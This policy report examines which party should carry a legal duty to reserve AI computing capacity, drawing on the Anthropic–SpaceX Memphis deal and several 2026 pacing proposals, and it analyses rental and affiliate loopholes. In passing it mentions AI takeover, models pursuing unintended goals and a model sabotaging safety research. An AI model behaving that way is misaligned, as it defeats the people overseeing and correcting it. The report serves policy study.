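# Who should carry a duty to reserve AI computing capacity: developers, cloud providers or hardware operators

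## What is a duty to reserve computing capacity, and whom could it bind?

A compute-reservation obligation is a legal duty to set aside a share of computing capacity for a stated purpose, though the phrase is not an established legal term. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Most proposals for such a duty name the companies that develop AI models. But frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, rent much of their hardware, so a legislature could also impose the duty on a cloud company, the owner of the chips or whoever runs the machines. The duty-bearer is the party the law makes responsible. Someone else may end up paying, since a cloud company or developer can pass the cost on to its customers.

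### What a reserve consists of

Computing capacity is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) running for one hour. Google, for example, rents about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX, the rocket company, for $920 million a month. That is roughly $11.50 per GPU-hour, according to *SpaceX* in the newsletter robonomics.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, most often the Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on the AI industry, converts them by comparing each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision form of calculation common in AI. The institute warns that a chip's real usefulness depends on the work it does. A company with several kinds of chips could therefore meet a quota set in H100-equivalents by reserving the chips least suited to the quota's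 purpose.

A percentage also doesn't specify when the capacity must be available. A site with 276,000 H100-equivalents can deliver about 200 million H100-equivalent hours in a month. A one-tenth reserve there could mean 27,600 H100-equivalents set aside permanently, 20 million hours a month supplied whenever the site has spare capacity, or a right to interrupt other work when the need arises. A research team that needs thousands of connected chips for three weeks would get little from 20 million scattered hours.

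Which form makes sense depends on what the reserve is for. The purpose most closely tied to frontier developers is safety research, meaning work that makes models less likely to cause harm. Another purpose is service to customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares for both. Gan's model divides a developer's compute among safety research, capabilities research (work that makes models more capable) and external inference (running finished models for outside customers). The three shares add up to one, so each extra unit for safety has to come from customers or from capabilities research. A law that guarantees both the safety share and the customer share therefore limits the share left for capabilities research, even without an explicit cap. A use cap limits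 the capabilities share directly and lets the developer decide where the rest goes.

Reserving capacity for academics or the public addresses a different complaint, that small users cannot get chips at all. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times, describes a start-up that needed 120 GPUs for two months and could not find a suitable contract. Cloud providers had moved to multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% of the price due up front. University laboratories seek capacity in the same market, usually with less money.

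A reserve could also serve emergencies or defence, for instance by giving a government computers to use for finding and fixing software flaws during a large cyberattack. Such a reserve has to be available within hours, so either the chips stand idle until they are needed, which is expensive, or their ordinary users accept possible interruptions.

Who is better placed to carry the duty depends on which of these purposes the reserved capacity serves. Safety research on an unreleased model requires the model and people who know it, and a cloud company has neither. Academic access requires machines and a login, which a cloud company can supply without a developer's help.

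### The parties behind one rented chip

Nvidia sells GPUs to almost everyone in the market, while Google and Amazon design their own chips, TPUs and Trainium. Chip makers sometimes lease equipment instead of selling it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom for TPU capacity, at a rent of about $161.2 billion before interest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

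The duty could also bind the chips' legal owner. This may be a cloud company or a developer, but it may also be a financing vehicle, a company that exists to hold the chips, borrow against them and collect rent. *Anthropic's S-1*, a market commentary from Augment, describes a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that stays off Anthropic's balance sheet and that the arrangers were spreading among several lenders. The owner in such a deal may have no engineers and no access to the machines, so a duty on "the owner" could bind a company that has only a claim to rent.

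The chips need a building with power and cooling, and the landlord is often yet another company. Anthropic has begun to assemble these layers itself under the name Anthropic Direct. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* describes how it leases chips directly and places them in dedicated facilities that others operate on its behalf. This lets it contract for the building and the hardware separately.

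The operator runs the computers day to day. Its staff replace failed parts, keep the network up and control who can access the machines. Defining the operator in a statute is harder, and a later section discusses it. The cloud company sells access to computers. The Atlantic Council's *Cloudbusting* defines cloud computing as metered, on-demand access to computing resources, in which the customer specifies a workload (a set of computing tasks) and the provider runs it. The operator and the cloud company are often the same firm, but a cloud company can also sell capacity housed in someone else's building.

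There may be a reseller between the cloud company and the user. The Hindustan Times article reports that San Francisco Compute vets data centres and rents out their capacity to AI companies, and that some venture-capital firms now reserve clusters of chips and rent them to the start-ups they fund. Start-ups that bought too much capacity have unintentionally become resellers.

The tenant developer decides what runs on the chip, and the final customer sends questions or code. The same company can hold more than one role in this chain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic.

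The cloud industry distinguishes hyperscalers from neoclouds. Hyperscalers are very large general providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell storage, databases and many other services besides access to AI chips. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies that buy AI chips mainly to rent them out.

A duty to reserve computing capacity presupposes the power to decide who uses it, and that power depends at least as much on the form of the contract as on the type of company. In an ordinary cloud service, the tenant gets a virtual machine, a slice of a computer that the provider's software creates and manages. In bare-metal rental, the tenant gets full control of whole machines, with none of the provider's software between it and the hardware. In colocation, the tenant rents space, power and cooling and brings its own machines. The landlord can cut the electricity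 but has no chips of its own there to reserve. The word "provider" therefore covers companies with very different powers over the same kind of chip.

### One site in Memphis

These roles separated within about two years at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company xAI built it to run its own models. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a record based on satellite images, permits and company statements, says construction began in a former Electrolux building in April 2024. The site had computing capacity equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips by that September and about 276,000 by July 2025, with 340 megawatts of power for the computers. SpaceX later acquired xAI, whose legal entity is now named SpaceX.AI.

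On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all of the site's capacity. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company put the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, available within the month. Epoch estimates it at 276,000 H100-equivalents, a little under a quarter of its central estimate of all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

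In its share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements" that give Anthropic access to capacity, although news reports usually call the deal a lease. SpaceX's wording fits an arrangement in which it keeps running the machines and Anthropic decides what they do, but the title alone does not prove this. On this reading, Nvidia made the chips, SpaceX's AI subsidiary owns them, SpaceX operates them and Anthropic is the tenant. The final customers include subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans, for whom Anthropic said it wanted the capacity.

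The separation between developer and supplier is less clear at the neighbouring site, Colossus 2. Musk wrote that he was comfortable leasing out Colossus 1 because his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Within two weeks, the deal had expanded to include part of Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5. SpaceX is therefore a frontier developer at that site while also supplying some of the machines there to a rival.

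The amount Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX has grown with the computing capacity. In May, SpaceX disclosed a fee of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October gave a higher maximum of $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

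That ceiling may not be reached, because either company can leave on 90 days' written notice once the periods in which neither may cancel end in January and March 2027. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), notice on the first possible days would end the contracts in late April and late June 2027. A summary of an analysts' meeting, which circulated on X on 11 November, said the deal would stop by mid-2027. Neither company confirmed this, and Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice.

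Much of the attention went to Musk's statement on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The press release did not include this condition, and neither Fortune (2026) nor Euronews (2026) could confirm that it was in the contract, so it is safest to treat it as a public statement by Musk. The 90-day exit appears in both companies' filings and is the broader power, because SpaceX can use it without alleging harm.

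If a regulator required Anthropic to reserve part of its computing capacity in Memphis for safety research until 2029, Anthropic could not meet that requirement alone, because SpaceX could take the machines back in mid-2027. Anthropic would have to find the reserve elsewhere. A duty on SpaceX would apply to the building regardless of the tenant, but SpaceX does not choose what Anthropic runs there.

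### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, thanks to its own TPUs. Epoch AI cautions that its data do not cover every owner.

Compute use is distributed differently from ownership. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers could use in December 2025, regardless of who owned it.

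| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Source of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Owns very little, rents from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Draws on its parent's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Owns very little, rents from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Draws on its parent's fleet |
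| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Has its own data centres, now lets part of them |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch put the world total at around 20 million in May 2026, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The dates do not match exactly, and Epoch calls its figures on developers' use tentative, but the rough proportions are clear enough. A duty on these five developers alone would reach less than a third of the world's AI compute, while a duty on the five largest owners would reach more than two thirds. Binding only the developers may be right if the duty is meant to support research on frontier models, but if it is meant to provide public access, this leaves out most of the chips.

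The two developers without their own fleets pay heavily for other companies' machines. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, according to figures in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which come from press reports of an audited statement. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November lists about $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. These commitments are for spending over many years to come, so they are a poor guide to how much hardware Anthropic uses today.

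Meta fits more than one category. It develops models, owns and operates data centres, and rents capacity from the neocloud CoreWeave, among others. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telephoned Meta's chief AI officer seeking capacity. Meta's managers debated whether to let Anthropic have chips and decided against it for now, according to people cited in the Hindustan Times article. Had they agreed, Meta would have been a developer, owner, tenant and supplier at once, as Google already is. Google trains models at DeepMind, rents TPUs to Anthropic and rents GPUs from SpaceX. A statute that sorts companies into "developers" and "providers" would have to place these firms in both groups or sort by what a company does with each block of chips.

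Outsiders cannot easily see how much computing capacity such companies keep for their AI laboratories and how much goes to cloud rental or other products, so Epoch's ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide. At Google, the division is a matter of internal politics, and co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process to move capacity to projects he favours.

Anthropic has no parent company with a computing fleet, but its hardware is just as hard to divide by purpose. Its filing, as quoted by Gan, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. Tom's Hardware quotes a similar phrase, "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the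 first half of 2026.

The pool has limits because it spans several kinds of chip, and Anthropic warned investors that it may be left with leased or dedicated hardware that poorly suits its needs if they change. Still, a company that manages its machines this way can choose where to hold a reserve. It could meet a quota for safety research on Amazon's chips and use every GPU in Memphis for customers. A quota on SpaceX would apply in Memphis itself. If a legislature bound both companies, it would have to decide whether one reserved chip in Memphis counted towards both duties.

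## What have proposals asked AI developers to set aside?

The best-known promise to reserve compute came from a developer, OpenAI. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the work of a new research team called Superalignment. The team was to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

The 20% was a fixed quantity, not a share of whatever capacity OpenAI would own or rent later. If the company's capacity quadrupled, the promised amount would fall to 5% of the total. The wording also left the timing open, so OpenAI could have kept the promise by providing a quarter of the amount each year or by providing almost all of it in the fourth year.

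In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the promised amount of compute and that the company's leadership had turned down the team's requests for GPUs. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote on X that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike's complaint supports Fortune's account but doesn't quantify the shortfall, and the pledge included no agreed way to measure it.

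In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. These budgets cover salaries and data as well as chips, so a company could meet the target by hiring people, without reserving any computing capacity. The proposal is not limited to frontier developers. It would also apply to a large cloud provider with a research division, though as a funder of research rather than a supplier of computing capacity.

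OpenAI could drop its pledge without penalty, and nobody was required to follow the recommendation in *Science*. The proposals that followed in 2026 are outlines for regulation, and they are stated in terms of compute instead of money.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing" AI, which means controlling how quickly the most capable systems arrive. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. The AI Futures Project's August paper, *How to pace the US frontier*, describes ways to start pacing within the United States. The group worked on the ideas for about a week and calls them tentative.

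One of its options would require frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute for external inference and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research, including training, experiments and the AI systems that help with both. The percentages are examples, and the government would adjust them as it measured how fast capabilities were growing.

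For Anthropic, a quarter of its compute at the end of 2025 would be about 298,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's central estimate. That is slightly more than all of Colossus 1. The 5% for capabilities research would be about 60,000 H100-equivalents.

The AI Futures Project chose customers as the main destination so that a company giving up most of its research compute could at least earn revenue from it. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on customers in early 2026, so to reach 70% it would have to expand that part of its business more than two and a half times or buy less capacity for everything else. If demand fell short, it could cut its prices or switch machines off. A statute would need to specify whether idle machines count in the total, because if they do, a company could break the law when demand is weak.

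A developer could also use the computing capacity that serves customers to support its own research. It could sell access to an outside firm that uses the model to generate training data, then buy that data. It could also train directly on records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on anything they keep from external inference.

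The safety minimum raises a harder problem, because much research improves both safety and capabilities. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent harm and also make the model a better product. The company knows far more than the regulator about what an experiment is for, and has a reason to call it safety research.

Requiring publication is meant to spare auditors from deciding whether the work is really safety research. They would only check that the company had published it. A company that used its reserved compute for capabilities research would have little to gain, because it would pay the full cost of the chips and then give the results to all its competitors. Outsiders could also spot the worst abuses themselves.

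Requiring companies to publish their research works less well when competitors can't use what they read. A company with more chips, or with a model that suits the published method, could still gain more than its rivals. The requirement can also weaken the research, because the most useful safety experiments may need the company's own production code, and a company that has to publish everything will keep that code out of them.

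The AI Futures Project accepts this trade-off and suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little damage even if companies spent all of it on capabilities research. Companies would publish all results, and all code apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more, case by case, but the auditors would have to make sure that any progress on capabilities was still disclosed. Once the arrangement produced enough safety research and not too much capabilities research, the minimum would rise to 25%.

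A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to nonprofits that work on AI safety. This part of the proposal depends least on the developer, because a cloud company could supply the same machines unless the nonprofit wanted to study an unreleased model.

The group considers one alternative design competitive with its own. Under it, the company would keep its safety research private, and auditors would confirm the research's purpose and estimate how much the company's main models stood to gain from it. The regulator would then adjust the minimum to account for that gain. This protects secrets better, but it again requires the judgment that publication was supposed to avoid.

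The AI Futures Project is confident that strong limits make sense around the point it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strong limits would already be good today, but all support a trial of a more moderate version. They suggest a safety minimum of 5–20% for the trial, partly because nobody has yet worked out the publication rules in practice.

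### A cap on capabilities research

In November, Larsen and Dean (2026), two of the group's writers, reversed the design. Their paper, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposes a use cap on capabilities research. A company would first regularly report how it used its compute, and an independent auditor would check the report, a process called verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). The cap would then apply to the reported figures.

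They illustrate it with a company before and after reallocation:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| All capabilities uses, with customer traffic that feeds training | 66% | 20% |

These figures are invented for an example company. The 20% in the last row is looser than the 15% cap in Larsen and Dean's main estimate. The freed compute goes to the other active uses roughly in proportion to their earlier shares, so research outside capabilities rises to 11%, well below the 25% that the August proposal would require for safety alone.

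Set-asides, like the August minimums, and use caps would affect the example company differently. Suppose the law required it to use 25% for safety research and set no other requirement. It could keep all 66% for capabilities uses and, with 7% idle, would have 2% left for its remaining customers and its misuse classifiers. No sensible business would do this, but it shows that a safety minimum alone doesn't guarantee slower capabilities research. The August plan relies on its customer minimum to cause the slowdown. A cap slows capabilities research directly, but a company can comply without doing more safety research.

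Whether a rule reserves a share of compute or caps its use also affects who could carry the duty. A cloud company can hold back a tenth of its machines for a stated group of users without knowing what its other tenants do. It can't enforce a cap on a developer's capabilities research in the same way, because the cap covers all the compute the developer uses and each supplier sees only its own part. This is an inference from how the two rules work. Larsen and Dean address their plan to AI companies and have the companies do the logging themselves.

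A cap still needs a definition of capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any compute that improves capabilities, even if the same work also improves safety. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training, and using models internally to help with any of these. AI classifiers and people would together sort the company's workloads. Larsen and Dean concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, and argue that the exact wording matters little as long as work outside the cap can't do much for capabilities. But auditors would have to judge each project's research results to tell whether that condition holds.

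The wide boundary also puts some safety research in the capped category. Under the August rule, a mixed project could count towards the safety minimum if the company published it. Under the November rule, the same project would compete with ordinary training runs for the 15%. A company might then choose safety work with no commercial use, or drop the mixed project.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that capabilities rise sharply. They call the estimate rough and say a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to put a longer-lasting policy in place.

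The figure depends on companies obeying the cap from the first month and on how much research slows with fewer chips. In the August modelling, the AI Futures Project ran its forecasting model with the median assumptions of two of its members and applied the minimums once companies reached Automated Coder. It gave capabilities research its 5% and added another 5% for capabilities gains that leak out of safety research. It therefore assumed that a fifth of the safety compute would in effect go to capabilities work, and a larger share would shorten the delay.

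A percentage cap also lets the absolute amount of capabilities compute grow with a developer's total capacity. A fall from 66% to 15% cuts capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4, so a developer that expanded its total capacity 4.4 times could use as much as before. It could expand by renting chips instead of building capacity. For every 85 chips it rented to serve customers, the cap would allow it 15 more for capabilities research.

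The Substack post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* by felipecalerof proposes a hard limit on the compute companies put into internal research and, below that limit, a tax that rises with the amount they use. A separate limit on the size of any single training run would make evasion harder. The hard limits are for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a model that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, while the tax is for dangers that grow gradually with capabilities. The tax would give a company a reason to stop at 12% when the cap is 15%, which the cap alone would not, because each further GPU-hour of research would cost it more.

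### Reallocation after a risk threshold

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, wants compute moved only if there is evidence of danger. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose that the government identify the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company's work passed a threshold, the government would consider moving resources out of that work. Those resources could go to wider use of existing AI, safety research, or making society more resilient to AI-related harm.

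They give several examples of a threshold but do not formally propose any of them. One is improvement from one model to the next that exceeds a set rate. Another is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. They also mention a system helping to make a biological weapon with cheap commercial equipment, and incidents in which misbehaving AI causes more than a set amount of damage.

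Fist and colleagues would leave the split between capabilities research and safety techniques to guidelines from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the US Department of Commerce, and don't give a percentage themselves. The guidelines should also explain how to move researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable. Passing a threshold would not automatically create any obligation, and they write more about "incentivizing" reallocation than about requiring it. They don't think the automation of AI research justifies such a step yet.

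Fist, Khan and colleagues add in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version for the newsletter Noahpinion, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages. One of their criteria is that a policy should have small downsides, or clear benefits, even if automated research turns out to be harmless. A permanent 25% reserve would have trouble meeting that test. A conditional reserve meets it easily, but it has to work at short notice, when the regulator may have only weeks to act and the companies have never practised moving their compute.

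Their report also touches on reserves for public and defensive purposes. Resilience, which would receive some of the reallocated resources, includes protection against cyberattacks and disease. In a separate recommendation, Fist and colleagues call for shared clusters on which researchers could develop and try to break tools for verifying how AI chips are used. They would ask AI companies and hyperscalers to contribute the hardware, so cloud companies would directly supply capacity for a public purpose, though voluntarily. A single rack-scale system can cost more than $3 million and a good cluster might cost tens of millions, but these amounts are tiny compared with a quarter of Anthropic's compute.

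The main terms of the proposals are as follows:

| Proposal | Share | Purpose | Trigger | Party bound | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge (2023) | 20% of compute secured by July 2023, over four years | Control of very capable AI | None | OpenAI, by its own promise | Set-aside |
| Bengio and colleagues (2024) | At least a third of AI research budgets | Safety and ethical use | None | Technology companies and public funders, by appeal | Set-aside of money |
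| AI Futures Project (August 2026) | At least 70% for external inference and 25% for safety | Slower capability growth, more safety research | Around Automated Coder, with trials earlier | Frontier AI companies | Two set-asides |
| Larsen and Dean (November 2026) | At most 15% for capabilities research | Time for a more durable policy | A start date, January 2027 in their estimate | AI companies | Use cap |
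| Fist and colleagues (August 2026) | No fixed share | Wider use, safety and resilience | A risk threshold | Frontier AI companies, mainly through incentives | Left to guidelines |

### Objections to fixed shares

The most common objection is that limiting American companies would let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project replies that China might adopt similar rules, and that if it didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if American development stopped completely. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models by training on their outputs and adopting their methods, so slower American progress would give them less to copy.

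ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar view in more detail. It puts China six to seven months behind the United States and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American ones so closely. Limits on compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses proportionally less capability.

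The article's figures allow a rough check on the 15% cap, though neither ChinaTalk nor Larsen and Dean make this calculation. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which past trends suggest should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. A cut by a factor of 4.4 would remove slightly more than two doublings, or about seven months. On compute alone, the United States would still be about six months ahead, and copying would narrow that lead further.

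Seven months is also shorter than the year that Larsen and Dean estimate, but it is based on a ratio from past trends, while their estimate concerns a future in which AI systems do much of the research and the supply of chips may matter more. The seven-month figure also assumes that Chinese and American companies divide their compute in the same way. It supports the view that the cap would cause a delay of months and not of many years, but it can't show whether China would overtake.

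Another objection, which the AI Futures Project itself raises, is that setting aside a constant percentage causes most of the delay while models are still fairly weak. The project would rather have the delay later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. A constant percentage also stays the same however carefully a company works. A developer that catches its own model sabotaging research should withdraw that model, but the percentage rule neither requires nor rewards doing so.

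For these reasons the group would ideally limit risk, with independent assessors estimating the danger each company creates. It still sees advantages in percentages, which are simple to state and apply equally to every frontier company, so a government would find it harder to use them against a company it disliked. If an official took a bribe to ignore a breach, the evidence would be clearer than in a dispute over an assessor's opinion.

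In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a pause but proposes legislation to slow development, with risk assessments, mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he too prefers an alternative to capping compute, in which a qualified agency would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The article adds that he gives no values for these thresholds.

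Amodei's position obviously suits Anthropic commercially, since a 15% cap would constrain its research, while a threshold with no number attached does not yet constrain any company. But he has also accepted some commercial disadvantage. Diario TI reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei describes these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, which was roughly the status of OpenAI's 20% pledge.

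Larsen and Dean argue that nearly every approach, including thresholds and safety rules, needs a reliable account of where the compute went, because a company could follow any rule on the machines it reports and ignore it on machines it hides. The longer web edition, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), suggests publishing that account every two weeks and eventually including it in financial disclosures, where false statements carry liability.

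Liability deters companies from lying in their disclosures, but it does less to deter them from leaving work out. Companies could label capabilities research as something else or use external compute without explicit deception, and these are among the abuses that worry Dean and Larsen most. They recommend that companies state explicitly in each disclosure that they are doing neither.

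## How can renting take a developer outside the duty, and can better drafting prevent it?

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute, of which it owns 40 and rents 60, and the law requires it to reserve 25% for safety research. If the law counts only the hardware the developer owns, the reserve is 10 units. The developer could reduce the reserve to zero by selling its 40 units to a finance company and renting them back, an arrangement called a sale and leaseback, while the same staff continued the same work on the same machines. If the law counts all the compute the developer uses, the reserve is 25 units both before and after the sale.

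| What the law counts | Units counted | Reserve at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Owned hardware | 40 | 10 |
| Owned hardware, after a sale and leaseback | 0 | 0 |
| All compute used, before or after the sale | 100 | 25 |

A developer might sell its chips simply to raise cash. An ownership rule would give it a second reason to sell, because the sale would free 10 units for other work and cost only the finance company's margin.

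OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, so they wouldn't need to sell any to keep nearly all of their compute outside a duty on owned hardware. On Epoch AI's central estimates, they had almost half of the compute available to the five leading developers at the end of 2025. The duty would instead fall on Google, Meta and SpaceX, and Google could owe a reserve on TPUs that Anthropic was renting from it.

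The gap is wider if the law caps capabilities research instead of reserving compute for safety. Under a 15% cap that counts only owned machines, the developer in the example could use 6 of its own 40 units for capabilities research, plus all 60 rented ones, for a total of 66. The company in Larsen and Dean's illustration used 66% of its compute for capabilities before any cap. If it owned 40% of its hardware and rented the rest, it could obey the cap without changing anything.

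### Counting compute by who uses it

Renting takes a developer outside the duty only if the duty depends on who owns the machines. Developers mostly rent because chips are scarce and data centres take years to build, not to avoid regulation. The price of renting an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract has risen 60% in the past year, according to figures from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis in the Hindustan Times article. A law that discouraged renting would mostly hurt companies that have no other way to get chips.

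Larsen and Dean's plan already counts use, since each company would keep a database of all the compute "that the company uses", measured in GPU-hours. The entry for a research job would list the person responsible, the chip type, the time, the code and the datasets, and would link to any further jobs or AI agents the job started. The entry has no field for the machine's owner, so an experiment on a rented chip in Memphis would be recorded the same way as one on the company's own hardware.

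The AI Futures Project is less precise in its August paper. It would have companies use minimum fractions of "their compute", which could mean the compute they own or the compute they use. In a statute, that ambiguity could be the difference between 10 units and 25, though it hardly matters in a set of tentative ideas. Gan also starts with a single total, "a committed stock of compute", which the developer then divides among its uses.

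A legislature that chose to count use would still have to define it, including whether it covers capacity that a developer has contracted for but not received. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the newspaper that suppliers often cancel announced projects or build much less than they promised. Arcee, a start-up, lost a deal for funding and computing capacity when its partner's data centre ran late. If the law counted contracts, companies in this position would have to reserve a quarter of the capacity they had been promised, even though they hadn't received it. It makes more sense to count capacity from the day the supplier delivers it.

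Idle machines are a smaller problem. Larsen and Dean treat compute as idle if it is switched off or not in use, including spares, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. They put it at 7% in their example. Excluding 7 idle units in the 100-unit case would lower the reserve from 25 to 23.25. Developers would have little reason to leave machines idle to avoid the duty, since they would have to idle four units to reserve one fewer.

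Resale, such as the cloud companies' sales of Claude, is harder to classify. If a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own machines for its own customers, either company could reasonably count as the user. Suppose such sales use 20 units on top of the developer's own 100. Including those units in the developer's total would raise its safety reserve from 25 units to 30. But if the law also required at least 70% of the total to go to customers, including them would make that minimum easier to meet, because a developer that devoted 70 of its own 100 units to customers would now have 90 out of 120, or 75%. The developer would want to include the extra units when calculating its customer share but not when calculating its safety reserve, so the statute should use the same total for both.

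A reserve set as a percentage of compute used also shrinks when a rental contract ends. If the developer lost its 60 rented units, it would have 40 left and owe a reserve of 10. A fixed reserve, as in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, would stay the same.

### Work done by affiliates and contractors

Even if the duty is based on the compute a developer uses, the developer can reduce it by moving work to a sister company. Suppose the sister company takes over 20 of the developer's 100 units, does the same training there and hands back the finished model. The developer now uses 80 units, so its required reserve falls from 25 units to 20. A statute can deal with this by adding together the compute used by all companies under common control, which brings the total back to 100 and the reserve to 25.

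Such a group rule can easily cover too much computing. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that also use large amounts of computing for other products. If a group uses 300 units and its laboratory uses 100 of them, a reserve of a quarter of the group's total is 75 units, or three-quarters of what the laboratory has. The statute therefore has to specify which companies belong to the group and which of their activities count, such as developing frontier models and running them for customers. If its definition of control included small stakes, it could also add the entire fleets of Amazon and Google, which are investors in Anthropic, to Anthropic's total.

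Common control also doesn't cover an independent contractor. A contractor could use 20 units of its own to produce training data and sell the data to the developer. The data could be synthetic, meaning that a model wrote it. The AI Futures Project also mentions reinforcement-learning rollouts, in which a model attempts tasks so that its graded attempts can help train it.

The group's proposed ban on buying AI-generated data restricts what goes into training, so it applies even if the developer has never owned or rented the machines that produced the data. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check compliance. The group thinks interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might suffice if the penalties were harsh enough.

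The ban on outside data could cover exam questions that a supplier paid people to write, because a strict auditor could call them AI-generated even if a model only checked their grammar. But the ban doesn't cover a new training algorithm, because an algorithm isn't data. The developer could buy one without breaking its promise, even if a contractor spent thousands of GPU-hours finding it.

A legislature could allow these purchases but count the seller's compute toward the developer's total. This option is an inference from the example, where adding the contractor's 20 units to the developer's 80 would restore the reserve of 25. The seller would have to report how many GPU-hours it had used, and the law would need a rule for data that several developers bought. Counting the full amount for each buyer would overstate the total compute, but dividing it among them would mean revising every buyer's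 total whenever the seller sold the data to another developer.

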